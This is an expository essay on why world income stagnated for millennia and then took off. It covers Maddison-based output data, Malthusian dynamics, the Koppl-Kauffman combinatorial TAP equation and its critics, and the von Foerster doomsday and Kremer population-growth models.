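# The industrial revolution as a combinatorial explosion: long stagnation, sudden takeoff, and what the model implies for AI

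## The long stagnation and the takeoff that followed

The industrial revolution was the change from hand production to machine industry that began in Britain in the late eighteenth century and later spread to most of the world. Until then, ordinary people had lived about as well as their distant ancestors, but afterwards incomes in the industrial countries rose from one generation to the next. Scholars still disagree about the cause. In *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (2018), Roger Koppl, Abigail Devereaux, Jim Herriot and Stuart Kauffman call the long stagnation and the sudden rise after it the central problem of social science, and argue that the change needed no special cause. In their model, people make new things by combining old ones, and the number of possible combinations grows far faster than the number of things, so the long stagnation had to end in a combinatorial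 explosion.

### World output per person

Economists usually measure the change by world output per person, the value of a year's goods and services divided by the number of people. To compare countries and centuries, they convert it into international dollars, each of which buys what one US dollar bought in the United States in a chosen base year. Using 1990 as the base year, Koppl and colleagues put output per person between about 450 and 700 dollars before the industrial revolution, at about 870 in 1870 and at over 7,600 in 2008. These figures match those of the British economist Angus Maddison, who estimated 467 dollars for the year 1, 450 for 1000, 616 for 1700 and 667 for 1820. From the year 1 to 1820, output per person grew by an average of 0.02 percent a year, a rate at which it would take some 3,500 years to double.

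Economic historians at Groningen and elsewhere now maintain Maddison's series as the Maddison Project. The 2023 version covers 169 countries up to 2022 (Bolt and van Zanden, *Maddison Project Database 2023*, 2024) and is still listed as the latest in freerangestats.info's *Long term economic growth rates* (2026). *The Maddison Project* (Groningen Growth and Development Centre, 2024) reports that world output per person rose by 1,271 percent, or almost fourteenfold, between 1820 and 2020. It adds that there were pockets of growth earlier, but that the world economy began to accelerate only after 1820.

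The new release changes the estimates for the centuries before that date less than one might expect, because its figures for whole regions start in 1820, according to Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2024). The same publisher's *Global average GDP per capita over the long run* (2025) extends the world estimate back to the year 1 by applying growth rates from Maddison's final database of 2010. The flat part of the curve is therefore still largely Maddison's own work, and scholars dispute how far to trust it.

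In a chapter for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the economic historians Bolt and van Zanden give levels in 2011 dollars, based on the project's 2020 update. They also give a factor of 1.59 for US inflation between 1990 and 2011, which can be used to convert the older figures from 1990 dollars to 2011 dollars.

| Period | Koppl and colleagues, 1990 dollars | The same, times 1.59 | Bolt and van Zanden, 2011 dollars |
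|---|---|---|---|
| Before the takeoff | 450–700 | about 715–1,115 | 1,174 (in 1820) |
| 1870 | 870 | about 1,380 | 1,498 |
| Recent | 7,600 (in 2008) | about 12,100 | 13,179 (in 2010); 14,700 (in 2016) |

The newer estimates of output per person are somewhat higher, but the increase is much the same. Output per person in 2016 was 12.5 times that of 1820, within the range of 11 to 17 times that Koppl and colleagues gave.

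The world average obscures large regional differences. Britain was already at 3,306 dollars in 1820 in Bolt and van Zanden's table, nearly three times the world figure. Sub-Saharan Africa reached about Britain's 1820 level only recently, with 3,491 dollars in 2016.

### The Malthusian economy

Technology advanced during the long stagnation. World population grew from about 170 million in the year 1, the figure in Koppl and colleagues' calibration, to roughly a billion in the early nineteenth century. Six times as many people had about the same standard of living or a slightly better one, so total output must have risen at least sixfold.

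The usual explanation is the Malthusian economy, named after the English clergyman Thomas Malthus, in which population growth absorbs extra output. Suppose farmers adopt a better plough. Harvests grow, families eat better, and more of their children survive. But the amount of land is fixed, so each additional worker adds less to the harvest than the one before. Income per person falls until births only balance deaths again, leaving the region with more people at the old income.

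A simple formula makes the mechanism exact. Let *A* stand for the level of technology and *L* for population, and hold the amount of land fixed. Income per person is then

*y = A / L^β*,

where *β* measures how strongly crowding on the land depresses income. Take *β* = 1/3 as an illustration. If *A* doubles, income doubles at once. Population then grows until *L*^(1/3) has doubled too, which means eight times as many people, and income is back where it began.

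The same formula gives the fastest technological progress that population growth can cancel. Income grows at the growth rate of technology minus *β* times the growth rate of population. Suppose that a well-fed population can grow by at most 3 percent a year. With *β* at 1/3, it can cancel technological progress of up to 1 percent a year. Cancelling progress of 0.03 percent a year takes population growth of only 0.1 percent, about the world's rate between the year 1 and 1800. If technology improves by 2 percent a year, population growth can cancel at most half of that, and income has to rise by at least 1 percent a year. Koppl and colleagues rely on this step in their account, in which technology eventually improved so quickly that population could not keep up.

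Such an economy can settle at an income above subsistence. Bolt and van Zanden report that subsistence in Maddison's prices was 350 to 400 dollars a year, and the world average before 1800 was higher. Income also need not rise as civilisation develops. Koppl and colleagues cite evidence that people of the Pleistocene, the age of hunting and gathering that ended about 12,000 years ago, may have lived no worse than their descendants just before the industrial revolution. This is possible in a Malthusian economy because farming could increase the population enormously without making each person richer.

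Income in a Malthusian economy can stay flat whether technology stagnates or improves steadily for thousands of years. Theories of the takeoff therefore need other evidence of technological progress before 1800, and population and total output are better guides than income.

### The demographic transition

If people had kept having larger families as their incomes rose, population growth would have kept reducing the gains in income per person. Instead, the richer countries went through the demographic transition, in which richer societies begin to have fewer children and population stops rising with output. Koppl and colleagues say the growth rate of world population began to decline around 1970.

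The combinatorial model does not explain the demographic transition, a limitation acknowledged in the paper, and it takes historical population estimates as an input. Economists who build "unified" growth models try to cover the whole sequence in one set of equations. In these models, parents choose how many children to have and how much to invest in each. The economy passes from a Malthusian regime to an intermediate one, in which income and population rise together, and then to modern growth, in which technology keeps advancing while population growth falls, so extra output mainly raises income per person. After the transition, more output no longer produces more people, and any theory in which people are the source of new ideas has to account for that.

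### Kinds of growth

Much of the argument over the takeoff is about how growth rates change over time. Linear growth adds the same amount every year, while exponential growth adds the same percentage, so its doubling time stays constant. In super-exponential growth, the percentage rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Hyperbolic growth is a super-exponential kind in which the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to current size, or to a power of that size.

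The table follows four quantities that all start at a size of 1 and all grow at first by 1 percent a year.

| Kind of growth | Growth rate | Years for the 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | falls as size rises | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | never |
| Exponential | stays at 1% | 69 | 69 | 69 | 69 | never |
| Super-exponential, milder than hyperbolic | 1% × (1 + natural logarithm of size) | 53 | 34 | 25.5 | 20 | never |
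| Hyperbolic | 1% × size | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.25 | in year 100 |

The last row needs some explanation, since it seems odd that anything could become infinite on a particular date. At size 1 the hyperbolic quantity grows by 1 percent a year, at size 2 by 2 percent and at size 4 by 4 percent. Each doubling therefore takes half as long as the one before it. The first takes 50 years, the next 25, the next 12.5, and the sum 50 + 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + … never passes 100. Infinitely many doublings fit into one century. In symbols, if *x* is the size and *t* the number of years, then

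*dx/dt = 0.01x²*, and so *x = 100 / (100 − t)*.

The size is 2 in year 50, 10 in year 90, and 100 in year 99. The blow-up comes in year 100, when the formula divides by zero.

If the growth rate rises only with the square root of size, the blow-up still happens, but later, in year 200. Accelerating growth does not always lead to a blow-up, though. In the milder super-exponential row, the doubling times also shrink, but so slowly that their sum has no limit, and the quantity therefore stays finite at every date.

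No real quantity becomes infinite, so in practice a blow-up date marks the point where a model stops applying. Koppl and colleagues recall a well-known case from 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and his co-authors projected the growth of world population and, with deliberate mock precision, put the blow-up on Friday, 13 November 2026. In 2026 the population is a little over eight billion, and its growth rate has been falling for half a century.

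World output per person has not followed any single row of the table. The levels in Bolt and van Zanden's chapter imply that it would double in about 140 years at the growth rate of 1820 to 1870, and in about 70 years at the rate of 1870 to 1950. For 1950 to 2024, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives average growth of 2.07 percent a year, mostly from Maddison Project data, which implies a doubling time of about 34 years. The shortening doubling time across these three periods looks like super-exponential growth, but since 1950 growth has ranged from about 1.3 to about 3 percent a year by decade, with no upward trend.

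### What the shape of the graph can prove

The stagnation and takeoff are usually drawn as a line that runs along the bottom of the page for centuries and then shoots up at the right-hand edge. Koppl and colleagues call this shape a hockey stick and treat it as something any explanation of modern growth must reproduce. Reproducing it is a weak test of an explanation, because a plain exponential has the same shape.

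A quantity that grows by exactly 1 percent a year for a thousand years looks like a plateau followed by a takeoff on a linear chart, even though its growth rate never changes. If it starts at 1, it ends near 21,000. On a chart 20 centimetres high, the line climbs about 1.4 millimetres in the first 500 years and reaches one centimetre after 700. It passes the halfway mark around year 930, so the last 70 years take up half the height of the chart. The apparent date of the takeoff also depends on where the chart ends. If the series stops at year 700 and the chart is rescaled to fit, the takeoff appears some 300 years earlier.

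A logarithmic axis removes the illusion. Equal distances on it represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 1,000 to 10,000. Growth at a constant rate appears as a straight line, and freerangestats.info uses such a line as a reference for identifying faster and slower stretches in various countries' growth since 1900. Hyperbolic growth still curves upward, and a sudden change from one constant rate to another appears as a corner.

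The acceleration in income growth can also be shown without a graph. People cannot live for long below subsistence, which is roughly 560 to 640 dollars a year in 2011 dollars. World output per person was 1,174 dollars in 1820. If it had been growing at the modern rate of 2.07 percent a year, it would have been about 640 dollars in 1790 and below subsistence in every earlier century, which is impossible. By the same reasoning, growth from the year 1 to 1820 cannot have averaged much more than 0.04 percent a year. If the estimate for 1820 is even roughly right, the growth rate of income has since risen about fiftyfold.

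So the takeoff in income is more than an effect of the axis. But the subsistence argument limits only average growth over a long period. It would hold whether growth jumped around 1800 or crept upward for centuries beforehand, and it doesn't show how fast technology was improving while population growth absorbed the gains.

Researchers have offered three competing explanations for the change. Koppl and his co-authors attribute it to people combining existing goods into new ones, a process they model with what they call the TAP equation. Many growth economists attribute it to a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, and better ideas make it possible to feed more people. Other scholars look for causes particular to Britain or Europe, such as the institutions that followed England's revolution of 1688. If a general mechanism did produce one takeoff, it might produce another, which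 raises the question of whether AI could set it off.

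## The view that the industrial revolution was a combinatorial explosion

### Tinkering and the adjacent possible

In the combinatorial account of Koppl and colleagues, people make new things by modifying one existing good, as toolmakers did with the stone hand axe, or by combining several. The aeroplane combined the glider with the internal combustion engine. The first passenger trains, an example from ProSocial World's *Technological Evolution and the Inevitability of the Anthropocene* (2025), were colliery locomotives pulling horse coaches on rails. In 1977 the French biologist François Jacob compared natural selection to a tinkerer, who has no design in mind and builds something workable from whatever string, wood or cardboard is at hand. Jacob meant this as a metaphor, but Koppl and colleagues apply it literally to technology.

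The theoretical biologist Kauffman uses the term "the adjacent possible" for everything that people could make next from what they already have. Some 300,000 years ago, people had stones, sticks and string, so the adjacent possible included the hafted axe but not yet the train. Every invention enlarges the adjacent possible, because the new good can be combined with all the old ones. The table gives the number of possible combinations for three stocks of goods.

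| Goods | Pairs | Groups of three | Groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 210 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 19,600 | 230,300 |
| 300 | 44,850 | 4,455,100 | 330,791,175 |

Nearly all of these combinations are worthless, but the theory assumes only that a small, fixed share works and that people keep those. Making a new good uses labour and materials that could have made something else, so people will keep producing it only if it is worth more than what it displaces. On this reasoning, each new good that lasts also raises total output.

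*Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman, 2019) estimates roughly how the number of technologies grew, from perhaps a dozen kinds of stone tool 2.6 million years ago to several hundred kinds of tool in the late Ice Age, thousands in Mesopotamia 5,000 years ago and billions of kinds of "tool" today. These are guesses, and ProSocial World concedes that nobody can know how many technologies existed at a given date.

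Koppl and colleagues call their account deflationary because it needs no special cause. They say that the takeoff might have happened elsewhere or at another date, and that its arrival in England was largely accidental. In *Explaining Technology* (2023), a short book that develops the 2018 paper, Koppl, Cazzolla Gatti and colleagues say that the explosion of about 250 years ago was inevitable once the process had begun, at least two thousand years ago. Koppl credits the explosion to "slow, grinding probability taking its own sweet time".

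In this theory, bad rulers can delay a takeoff but not prevent it. The 2018 paper retells a story from the Roman writer Petronius, in which an artisan shows the emperor a cup of unbreakable glass. The emperor makes sure that nobody else knows the secret, then has the artisan killed for fear that the glass would make gold worthless. Such "grabbing" lowers the chance that a new combination succeeds, but in the model even a very low chance leads to a takeoff "with probability one".

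### The TAP equation

The equation takes its name from the theory of the adjacent possible. It describes how many kinds of goods exist at each step of time:

*M*ₜ₊₁ = *M*ₜ + *P* × [ α₁·C(*M*ₜ, 1) + α₂·C(*M*ₜ, 2) + α₃·C(*M*ₜ, 3) + … ]

- *M*ₜ is the number of distinct types of goods at step *t*. A second car of the same model does not count.
- C(*M*ₜ, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* goods out of *M*ₜ, as in the table above. C(50, 2), for example, is 1,225. The sum runs up to a combination of all the goods at once.
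- αᵢ is the share of combinations of *i* goods that are plausible enough to be candidates. It falls, or at least never rises, as *i* grows, because fitting many parts together is harder.
- *P* is the chance that a plausible combination yields a worthwhile new good during the step.

The product *P*αᵢ is therefore the chance that any given group of *i* goods produces something new. The term with *i* = 1 covers modifying a single good. In the 2018 version, *M* counts net additions, so the equation does not track goods that disappear.

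An extreme case shows how explosive the counting is. Suppose that every combination of two or more goods succeeds, that nothing is lost, and that people never modify single goods. Two goods form one pair, which gives a third good. Three goods form three pairs and one group of three, which makes four new goods and seven in all. Seven goods form 120 combinations, bringing the total to 127. The rule is that *M* goods become 2^*M* − 1, so the next number is 2^127 − 1, or about 1.7 × 10^38. The sequence 2, 3, 7, 127, 10^38 has no plateau worth the name. (If modifications of single goods always succeeded too, it would run 2, 5, 36 and then about 70 billion.)

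Oddly, the equation gives every combination a new chance to produce a good at each step, even if somebody has already tried it. In this example, the pair that produced the third good produces another at the next step.

The plateau occurs because, when there are few goods and perhaps one combination in a million works, many steps pass before anything new appears. Each new good then shortens the wait for the next one. If nobody can combine more than four goods at a time, the number of goods added per step eventually rises with the fourth power of *M*, and the percentage growth rate with the third power. This is hyperbolic growth, as defined in the previous section. Without a limit on the size of combinations, growth can be faster still.

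An equation that moves in whole steps never reaches infinity, because each step adds a finite number. A true blow-up requires continuous time. The difference has little practical importance, because in the four-good version the number of digits in *M* roughly quadruples with every step once the explosion is under way.

### Chance and loss

Steel and colleagues found three faults in the original equation. It produces fractions of goods, it leaves nothing to chance although invention is a chancy business, and it never lets a good disappear. Their version treats each invention as a random event in continuous time. When *n* goods exist, new ones arrive at the average rate

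λ(*n*) = α₁·C(*n*, 1) + α₂·C(*n*, 2) + … + αₙ·C(*n*, *n*),

where the α's now include the factor *P*. The average wait for the next good is 1/λ(*n*). Starting with *M*₀ goods, the expected time to the blow-up is just the sum of all the waits:

*E*[*T*] = 1/λ(*M*₀) + 1/λ(*M*₀ + 1) + 1/λ(*M*₀ + 2) + …

In the simplest case, only pairs combine, each at a rate of 1, and there are two goods at the start. Two goods form one pair, three form three and four form six, so the average waits for the next invention are 1, 1/3, 1/6, 1/10 and so on, which add up to 2. Infinitely many inventions therefore fit into a finite time, just as infinitely many doublings fit into a century of hyperbolic growth. Steel and colleagues prove that this happens with probability one whenever goods are never lost and combinations of at least two goods have some chance of success.

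Their main example starts with 10 goods. The chance is 0.01 for modifying one good, 0.0001 for combining a pair, and a hundred times smaller again for each additional component. The sum simplifies to λ(*n*) = 1.01^*n* − 1. The blow-up comes after 241.7 units of time on average, with a standard deviation of 12.3. Summing the waits separately gives an average of about 195 units to go from 10 goods to 100, and 47 to go from 100 to infinity. Going from 500 goods to infinity takes less than one unit.

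Steel and colleagues checked the formula with ten random simulations, each stopped at 5,000 goods. To simplify the computation, they limited combinations to four goods. The average time was about 250 steps, close to the theoretical value, and they concluded that the limit was not a severe restriction. This conclusion holds for their example, where larger combinations almost never succeed.

Allowing goods to disappear, as harness shops and buggies did after the car arrived, changes the results. Steel and colleagues gave every good a 1 percent chance of disappearing at each step and again ran ten simulations from 10 goods. Seven exploded and three lost all their goods. Runs that reached about 100 goods exploded soon afterwards, but until then either outcome was possible. These are the only two outcomes because a stock of goods that can both grow and shrink in this way never settles into a permanent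 balance.

The "with probability one" result therefore assumes that no good is ever lost. This assumption may hardly matter when the stock of goods is large. A bound derived by Steel and colleagues implies that if the loss rate in their example were halved, a stock of 10 goods would have less than a one in a thousand chance of dying out, and that chance would shrink with every good added at the start. The danger is more realistic for a small, isolated group. *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps* (Diamond 2026), a critique of the theory, cites the Tasmanians, who lost the ability to build boats after rising seas cut them off from Australia.

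Even if a takeoff is certain, it may be very distant. The expected time is inversely proportional to *P*, so a society in which combinations succeed half as often can expect to wait twice as long. If the wait is 2,000 years in one place and 4,000 in another, whatever causes the difference explains most of what historians want to know about the timing. *Explaining Technology* gives institutions only an auxiliary role. *Institutional diversity and innovative recombination*, a response in the *European Economic Review*, argues that they strongly affect how fast people recombine things and which combinations they try. Both claims can be true in the model, because the first is about whether a takeoff happens and the second is about when it happens.

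### Fitting the equation to world output

To compare the theory with history, Koppl and colleagues need to turn a number of goods into an amount of output. They use a standard production function,

*Y* = *M* × *K*^(1/3) × *L*^(2/3),

in which *Y* is world output, *K* the stock of capital such as tools and buildings, and *L* the population. *M*, the number of types of goods, takes the place that economists usually give to the level of technology. People save a quarter of output and add it to the capital stock, which loses 6 percent per step to wear (or nothing, in one variant). The model starts in AD 1 with output of 183 billion dollars, in 2011 prices, and 170 million people.

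For the TAP equation, Koppl and colleagues set *P* at about 0.0006 and αᵢ at 1/(6*i*)² for combinations of up to four goods and zero for larger ones. Some runs have 50 goods in AD 1, and another has 88. With these values, a pair of goods has about one chance in 240,000 of yielding something new during a step, and a group of four has about one in a million. They compare the simulated output with estimates for AD 1 to 2015 and find a reasonable fit, which ProSocial World calls almost perfect.

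The fit is weaker evidence for *M* than it may seem, because the model takes historical population estimates as an input, and these already have a hockey-stick shape. By a rough calculation, world output in the mid-2010s was about 109 trillion dollars (14,700 dollars per person times 7.4 billion people), nearly 600 times the figure for AD 1. Population rose about 43-fold over the same period. If capital keeps pace with output, 43 times as many people produce 43 times as much even without any change in technology. *M* then has to explain only the remaining rise of about 14-fold in output per person. Population growth therefore accounts for about 5.4 of the 9.2 doublings in world output.

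A 14-fold increase in output per person takes only about a sixfold increase in *M*, the number of goods, because capital grows too. When *M* doubles, output doubles at first, people save more, and the extra capital raises output again, so output per person eventually rises with *M* to the power of 3/2. When growth is fast, capital lags behind and *M* has to rise somewhat more.

Steel and colleagues acknowledge that population growth is one simple explanation for the shape of the output curve. They reply, correctly, that output per person has a similar shape, which is the better test. But in the theory, the number of goods explodes from thousands to billions, while the calibrated *M* goes from 50 or 88 to a few hundred. Steel and colleagues' own estimate for Mesopotamia, three thousand years before the model starts, is already in the thousands.

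The small numbers result from the units of *Y* and *K*, which determine how large *M* has to be because the production function has no scaling constant. With the paper's rates of saving and depreciation, output per person of about 1,075 dollars in AD 1 corresponds to roughly 65 goods, which is between the two starting values. If Koppl and colleagues had measured output in cents, the same equation would have given about 1,400 goods for that year. A count of goods cannot depend on the currency unit, so *M* behaves as an index of technology in the calibration, although it is listed in the paper's parameters as the number of distinct value-adding goods.

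#### Running the printed values

The following figures come from iterating the TAP equation with the paper's printed parameters (*P* = 0.0006 and 50 goods at the start). They are not in the paper itself.

| Step | Number of goods |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 25 | 60 |
| 50 | 89 |
| 60 | 157 |
| 63 | 358 |
| 64 | about 1,070 |
| 65 | about 58,000 |
| 66 | about 500 billion |

The first step adds only 0.28 of a good. After 50 steps the number of goods has not yet doubled, but after 66 it is too large to be meaningful. In continuous time, the blow-up comes after about 60 steps.

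Starting from 88 goods is like joining this run at about step 50, so the explosion comes after only about 15 steps. Both versions are supposed to cover the same two thousand years, so a step would have to last about 30 years in the run from 50 goods and well over a century in the run from 88. The 2018 paper doesn't state the length of a step, but its saving rate of 25 percent and wear of 6 percent are typical values for a single year. With yearly steps, *P* would need to be around 0.00002 for the run from 50 goods and even lower for the run from 88. The printed value of "about 0.0006" is therefore not enough to reproduce the published curves, though this doesn't show that the curves are wrong.

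The shape of the curve raises a more serious doubt, because the shape depends little on how long a step is. Suppose that each step is a year and that *P* is set so that output is right in the mid-2010s. Output per person in 1820 is then about 2,200 dollars in the run from 50 goods and about 5,000 in the run from 88, while Bolt and van Zanden's estimate is 1,174. Under these assumptions the model starts to take off too early and too gradually. Its figures for 1820 are about two and four times too high, but on a linear chart of total world output both runs would still appear to follow the hockey stick, because the errors would be only about 1 percent and 4 percent of the chart's height.

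The discrepancy would be smaller if the target were less exact, because a model allowed to fall short of output in recent decades can stay closer to the record in 1820. But a combinatorial explosion with at most four components is more gradual than the name suggests, and growth in income per person changed more abruptly around 1800 than it does in the model.

### Patents and complexity

*Explaining Technology* adds two tests. The first uses US patents filed between 1835 and 2010. A patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on, so researchers can trace its descendants, meaning the patents that cite it, the patents that cite those, and so on. Most patents have few descendants, and a few have a great many. The physicist Sergi Valverde, a co-author of the book, found that the number of descendants follows a power law, in which the frequency of patents falls by a constant factor each time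 the number of descendants doubles. The slope, which measures how steeply the frequency falls, was 1.30.

Simulations of the TAP equation can also produce such family trees by recording which goods gave rise to which. Steel and colleagues obtained a slope of about 1.20 in one run, after leaving out the rarest cases. ProSocial World reports that later simulations gave slopes between 1.10 and 1.35 depending on the parameters, a range that includes the real value.

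This is better evidence than the output curve in one respect, because nobody built the equation to imitate patent citations. The match shows that recombination can generate a family tree of roughly the right form. It would be stronger evidence if the parameters that fit world output also gave a slope of 1.30, but ProSocial World does not say whether they do. Diamond also objects that citations reflect more than technology. Patent examiners add about 40 percent of them, and the legal requirements and the tools for searching old patents have changed over time. This makes it hard to treat a close match as a measurement of how inventions descend from one another.

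The book's other test is whether goods have grown more complex, meaning that they have more parts. The earliest stone tools had one part, and a modern car has about 30,000. Diamond reports that the authors lack the data for a systematic test and rely on examples, and he easily finds counterexamples. Electric cars have fewer moving parts than petrol cars, and a single chip now does the work of many separate components in a computer.

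Diamond also argues that a model limited to combinations of four goods cannot produce anything with more than four parts. This objection is weak, as he half admits in a note, because the four goods may themselves be combinations. If each new good combines four equally complex ones, eight rounds are enough to produce a good with more than 65,000 parts. Still, finding that cars have more parts than hand axes does little to distinguish this theory from any other in which inventors build on earlier work, because some goods are bound to become more complex when new goods contain old ones.

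### Whether the fit is evidence for the theory

Diamond, an economist at the University of Nebraska Omaha, calls the TAP equation an exercise in curve-fitting, saying its parameters have no basis other than the curve they produce. He asks why 6 plausible combinations in 10,000 should succeed, what happens at other values, and what evidence besides the equation's fit shows that *P* is about 0.0006. Most of his critique makes a separate case, defending the role of inventors and entrepreneurs, and he also faults the theory for failing to explain why England industrialized first. He first presented the critique at a workshop on the theory, where Koppl, Kauffman and Devereaux were among those who commented on it.

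The authors regard the model's simplicity as an answer. In passages that Diamond quotes from the book, they count the equation's close fit under "such Spartan assumptions" as a strength and as strong evidence in its favour. This argument has some merit, because a process with unchanging rules produces both a long plateau and a takeoff, without a parameter change in 1760 or 1800. A theory with a separate cause for each phase would be easier to adjust to fit the record. The 2018 paper criticises an earlier growth model by the economist Charles Jones on similar grounds, saying that it reproduces the hockey stick only by using many parameters.

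But the calibrated model needs nine parameters of its own and takes population as an additional input, whereas Jones's model also has to generate population, which is harder. Diamond replies that the equation fits because of the simple assumptions, not in spite of them. He points to the rule that no more than four goods can combine, and quotes a 2025 paper by Kauffman and three co-authors that describes the TAP equation as a family of equations that can be tuned, to some extent, to each case.

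The limit of four is essential to the plateau. In the first step of the run that starts from 50 goods, groups of four supply 85 percent of the new goods. Allowing groups of five, with the chance given by the same formula, would make that step six times as large. With no limit, the world of AD 1 would gain some 30 million new kinds of goods in a single step, and there would be no plateau.

In Steel and colleagues' example the limit hardly mattered, because the chance of success fell a hundredfold with each extra component. In the calibration it falls far more slowly: a group of four is only sixteen times less likely to work than a single modification. The number of groups grows much faster than that, so the sum needs a cut-off. If the chance fell steeply enough, no cut-off would be needed, but the rate of fall would also need to be justified.

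The theory therefore predicts a plateau only if the chance of success changes in a particular way as more components are combined. This is plausible for technology, since most attempts to join five random objects fail. Researchers could try to measure it, for instance by comparing how often inventors succeed with two components and with four. Until someone does, the fit to world output shows only that the combinatorial process could have produced the record, not that it did, particularly since the fitted quantity rises only about sixfold in two thousand years.

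Diamond's other main objection is that the variety of goods is not the same as knowledge. The production function needs a measure of how much people can produce with given labour and capital. Henry Ford's assembly line raised that amount greatly while turning out identical black cars. When Steve Jobs returned to Apple, he cut the range of computers to four models. The iPhone replaced a telephone, a music player and a camera with one device. In each case knowledge grew while the variety of goods stayed the same or fell.

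A defender could count the assembly line as a new good used by manufacturers rather than shoppers, and the iPhone as an addition to the stock, since cameras did not vanish. This would preserve the definition but make *M* very hard to count. It also would not explain why each new item should raise output by the same amount. In the production function, a new kind of mop and the steam engine both add one to *M*. Koppl and colleagues criticise economists for reducing technology to a single number whose growth has no clear mechanism. Their equation supplies a mechanism, but *M* is also a single number once it enters the production function.

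The TAP equation also does not depend on population. Population enters the calibration as labour, but the equation would give the same inventions at the same dates with a tenth as many inventors, even though someone has to try the combinations. A sixfold rise in the number of goods multiplies the number of possible groups of four by more than 1,300, while population grew 43-fold over the same period. If a fixed share of those groups is tried at every step, as the equation requires, each person must on average try about thirty times as many as in AD 1. Martin Weitzman and Charles Jones, who have built their own combinatorial models, pay more attention to who tries the combinations.

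## The view that people and ideas multiplied each other

Another family of theories starts with the number of people, which the TAP equation leaves out. A larger population contains more potential inventors, and better technology feeds a larger population, so population and technology speed up each other's growth. A paper with hardly any economics in it made the kind of growth this loop produces famous.

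### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, tried to describe the whole growth of humanity with one formula. All three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. In most animal populations, they reasoned, crowding slows growth because the animals compete for food. People can communicate and form coalitions, so a larger human population might cope better with nature and grow faster. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958 and obtained

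*N* = 179 / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99,

where *N* is the population in billions and *t* the year. The formula typically missed the estimates by about 7 percent. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to population, and each doubling takes about half of the time left before the blow-up. The blow-up comes at 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026. They calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence of his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

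The exact day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that it was von Foerster's birthday. Von Foerster's paper gives a margin of five and a half years either way. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster never expected a doomsday and wanted to show that people would have to control their own population. Von Foerster's paper does propose a "peoplo-stat" that would hold population steady by lowering the birth rate.

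The next table compares the formula with what happened.

| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | a little over 6 |
| 2020 | 27 | about 7.8 |
| July 2026 | about 480 | 8.2–8.3 |

The last row uses two projections: 8.2 billion from the Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026), and 8.30 billion from the United Nations, which Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) reports. The 2020 figure is an estimate, counted back from the UN figure of 8 billion for November 2022 that DataReportal's *Digital 2026* gives.

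For three decades the formula underestimated world population. The historian Alan MacEachern, cited in UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), says that it was more accurate than most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s, and that population began to lag behind it only around 1993. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) shows that the growth rate had already peaked in 1968, at 2.1 percent a year, and had halved by 2020. When the predicted date passed, there were about 8.3 billion people, and their number was growing by 0.8 percent a year.

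Better-off people had begun to have fewer children. Von Foerster and colleagues had estimated that keeping the population constant would require cutting the birth rate to about half its level at the time. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) reports that the rate is now slightly below half that level. A formula based only on past population could not allow for this demographic transition, which is the main limitation of every theory in which higher output leads to a larger population.

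### Deriving the hyperbola

The 1960 paper assumed that population growth speeds up as population rises. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derived this acceleration from two economic assumptions.

The first concerns ideas. Only one farmer at a time can use a plough, but everyone can use the idea of a plough at once, and inventing it costs the same however many people benefit. Economists call such a good nonrival. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large makes twice as many inventions. With *A* for technology, *L* for population and *g* for inventiveness per person,

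growth rate of *A* = *g* × *L*.

The second assumption is the Malthusian economy, in which income per person is *A* / *L*^*β* and *β* is the strength of crowding. Population rises or falls until income is back at its old level, so *L*^*β* has to grow as fast as *A*:

growth rate of *L* = (1/*β*) × growth rate of *A*.

Putting the first equation into the second gives

growth rate of *L* = (*g*/*β*) × *L*, and so *L* = (*β*/*g*) / (*T* − *t*),

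where *T* is the date of the blow-up. This is hyperbolic growth. Both assumptions are necessary. If technology improved at a constant rate regardless of the number of inventors, population would grow only exponentially. If technology stood still, population would stop growing once the land was full.

One objection is that some populous countries, such as China and India, were poor for a long time and produced little new technology. Kremer replies that technology crosses borders, so the relevant population is everyone in contact. Belgium is richer than Zaire because it is better at using inventions, most of which came from elsewhere. He also allows that poor people may invent less. With *β* at one third, a larger population with the same technology would produce fewer inventions only if each person's chance of inventing rose faster than the cube of income. And over the long run, population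 grew because technology had improved, so the extra people were no poorer than their ancestors.

It may also matter how much people already know. Kremer adopts a more general equation from the economist Charles Jones:

*dA*/*dt* = *g* × *L*^*ψ* × *A*^*φ*.

The exponent *ψ* measures how fast invention rises with the number of people, and *φ* measures how far existing technology helps or hinders further invention. The simple version sets both to 1. If *φ* is below 1, each further percent of progress takes more work than the last. The growth rate of population is then proportional to *L* raised to the power *ψ* − *β*(1 − *φ*), so growth can still accelerate even as ideas get harder to find.

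### A million years of population

Kremer tested the prediction on population estimates from a million years ago, when there were perhaps 125,000 *Homo erectus*, to 1990, when there were 5.3 billion people. The figures before 200 BC are rough estimates from archaeology and anthropology. Even so, the acceleration is very large. Population grew by less than 0.001 percent a year between 200,000 BC and 10,000 BC, 0.037 percent from then to the year 1, and 0.073 percent from the year 1 to 1600.

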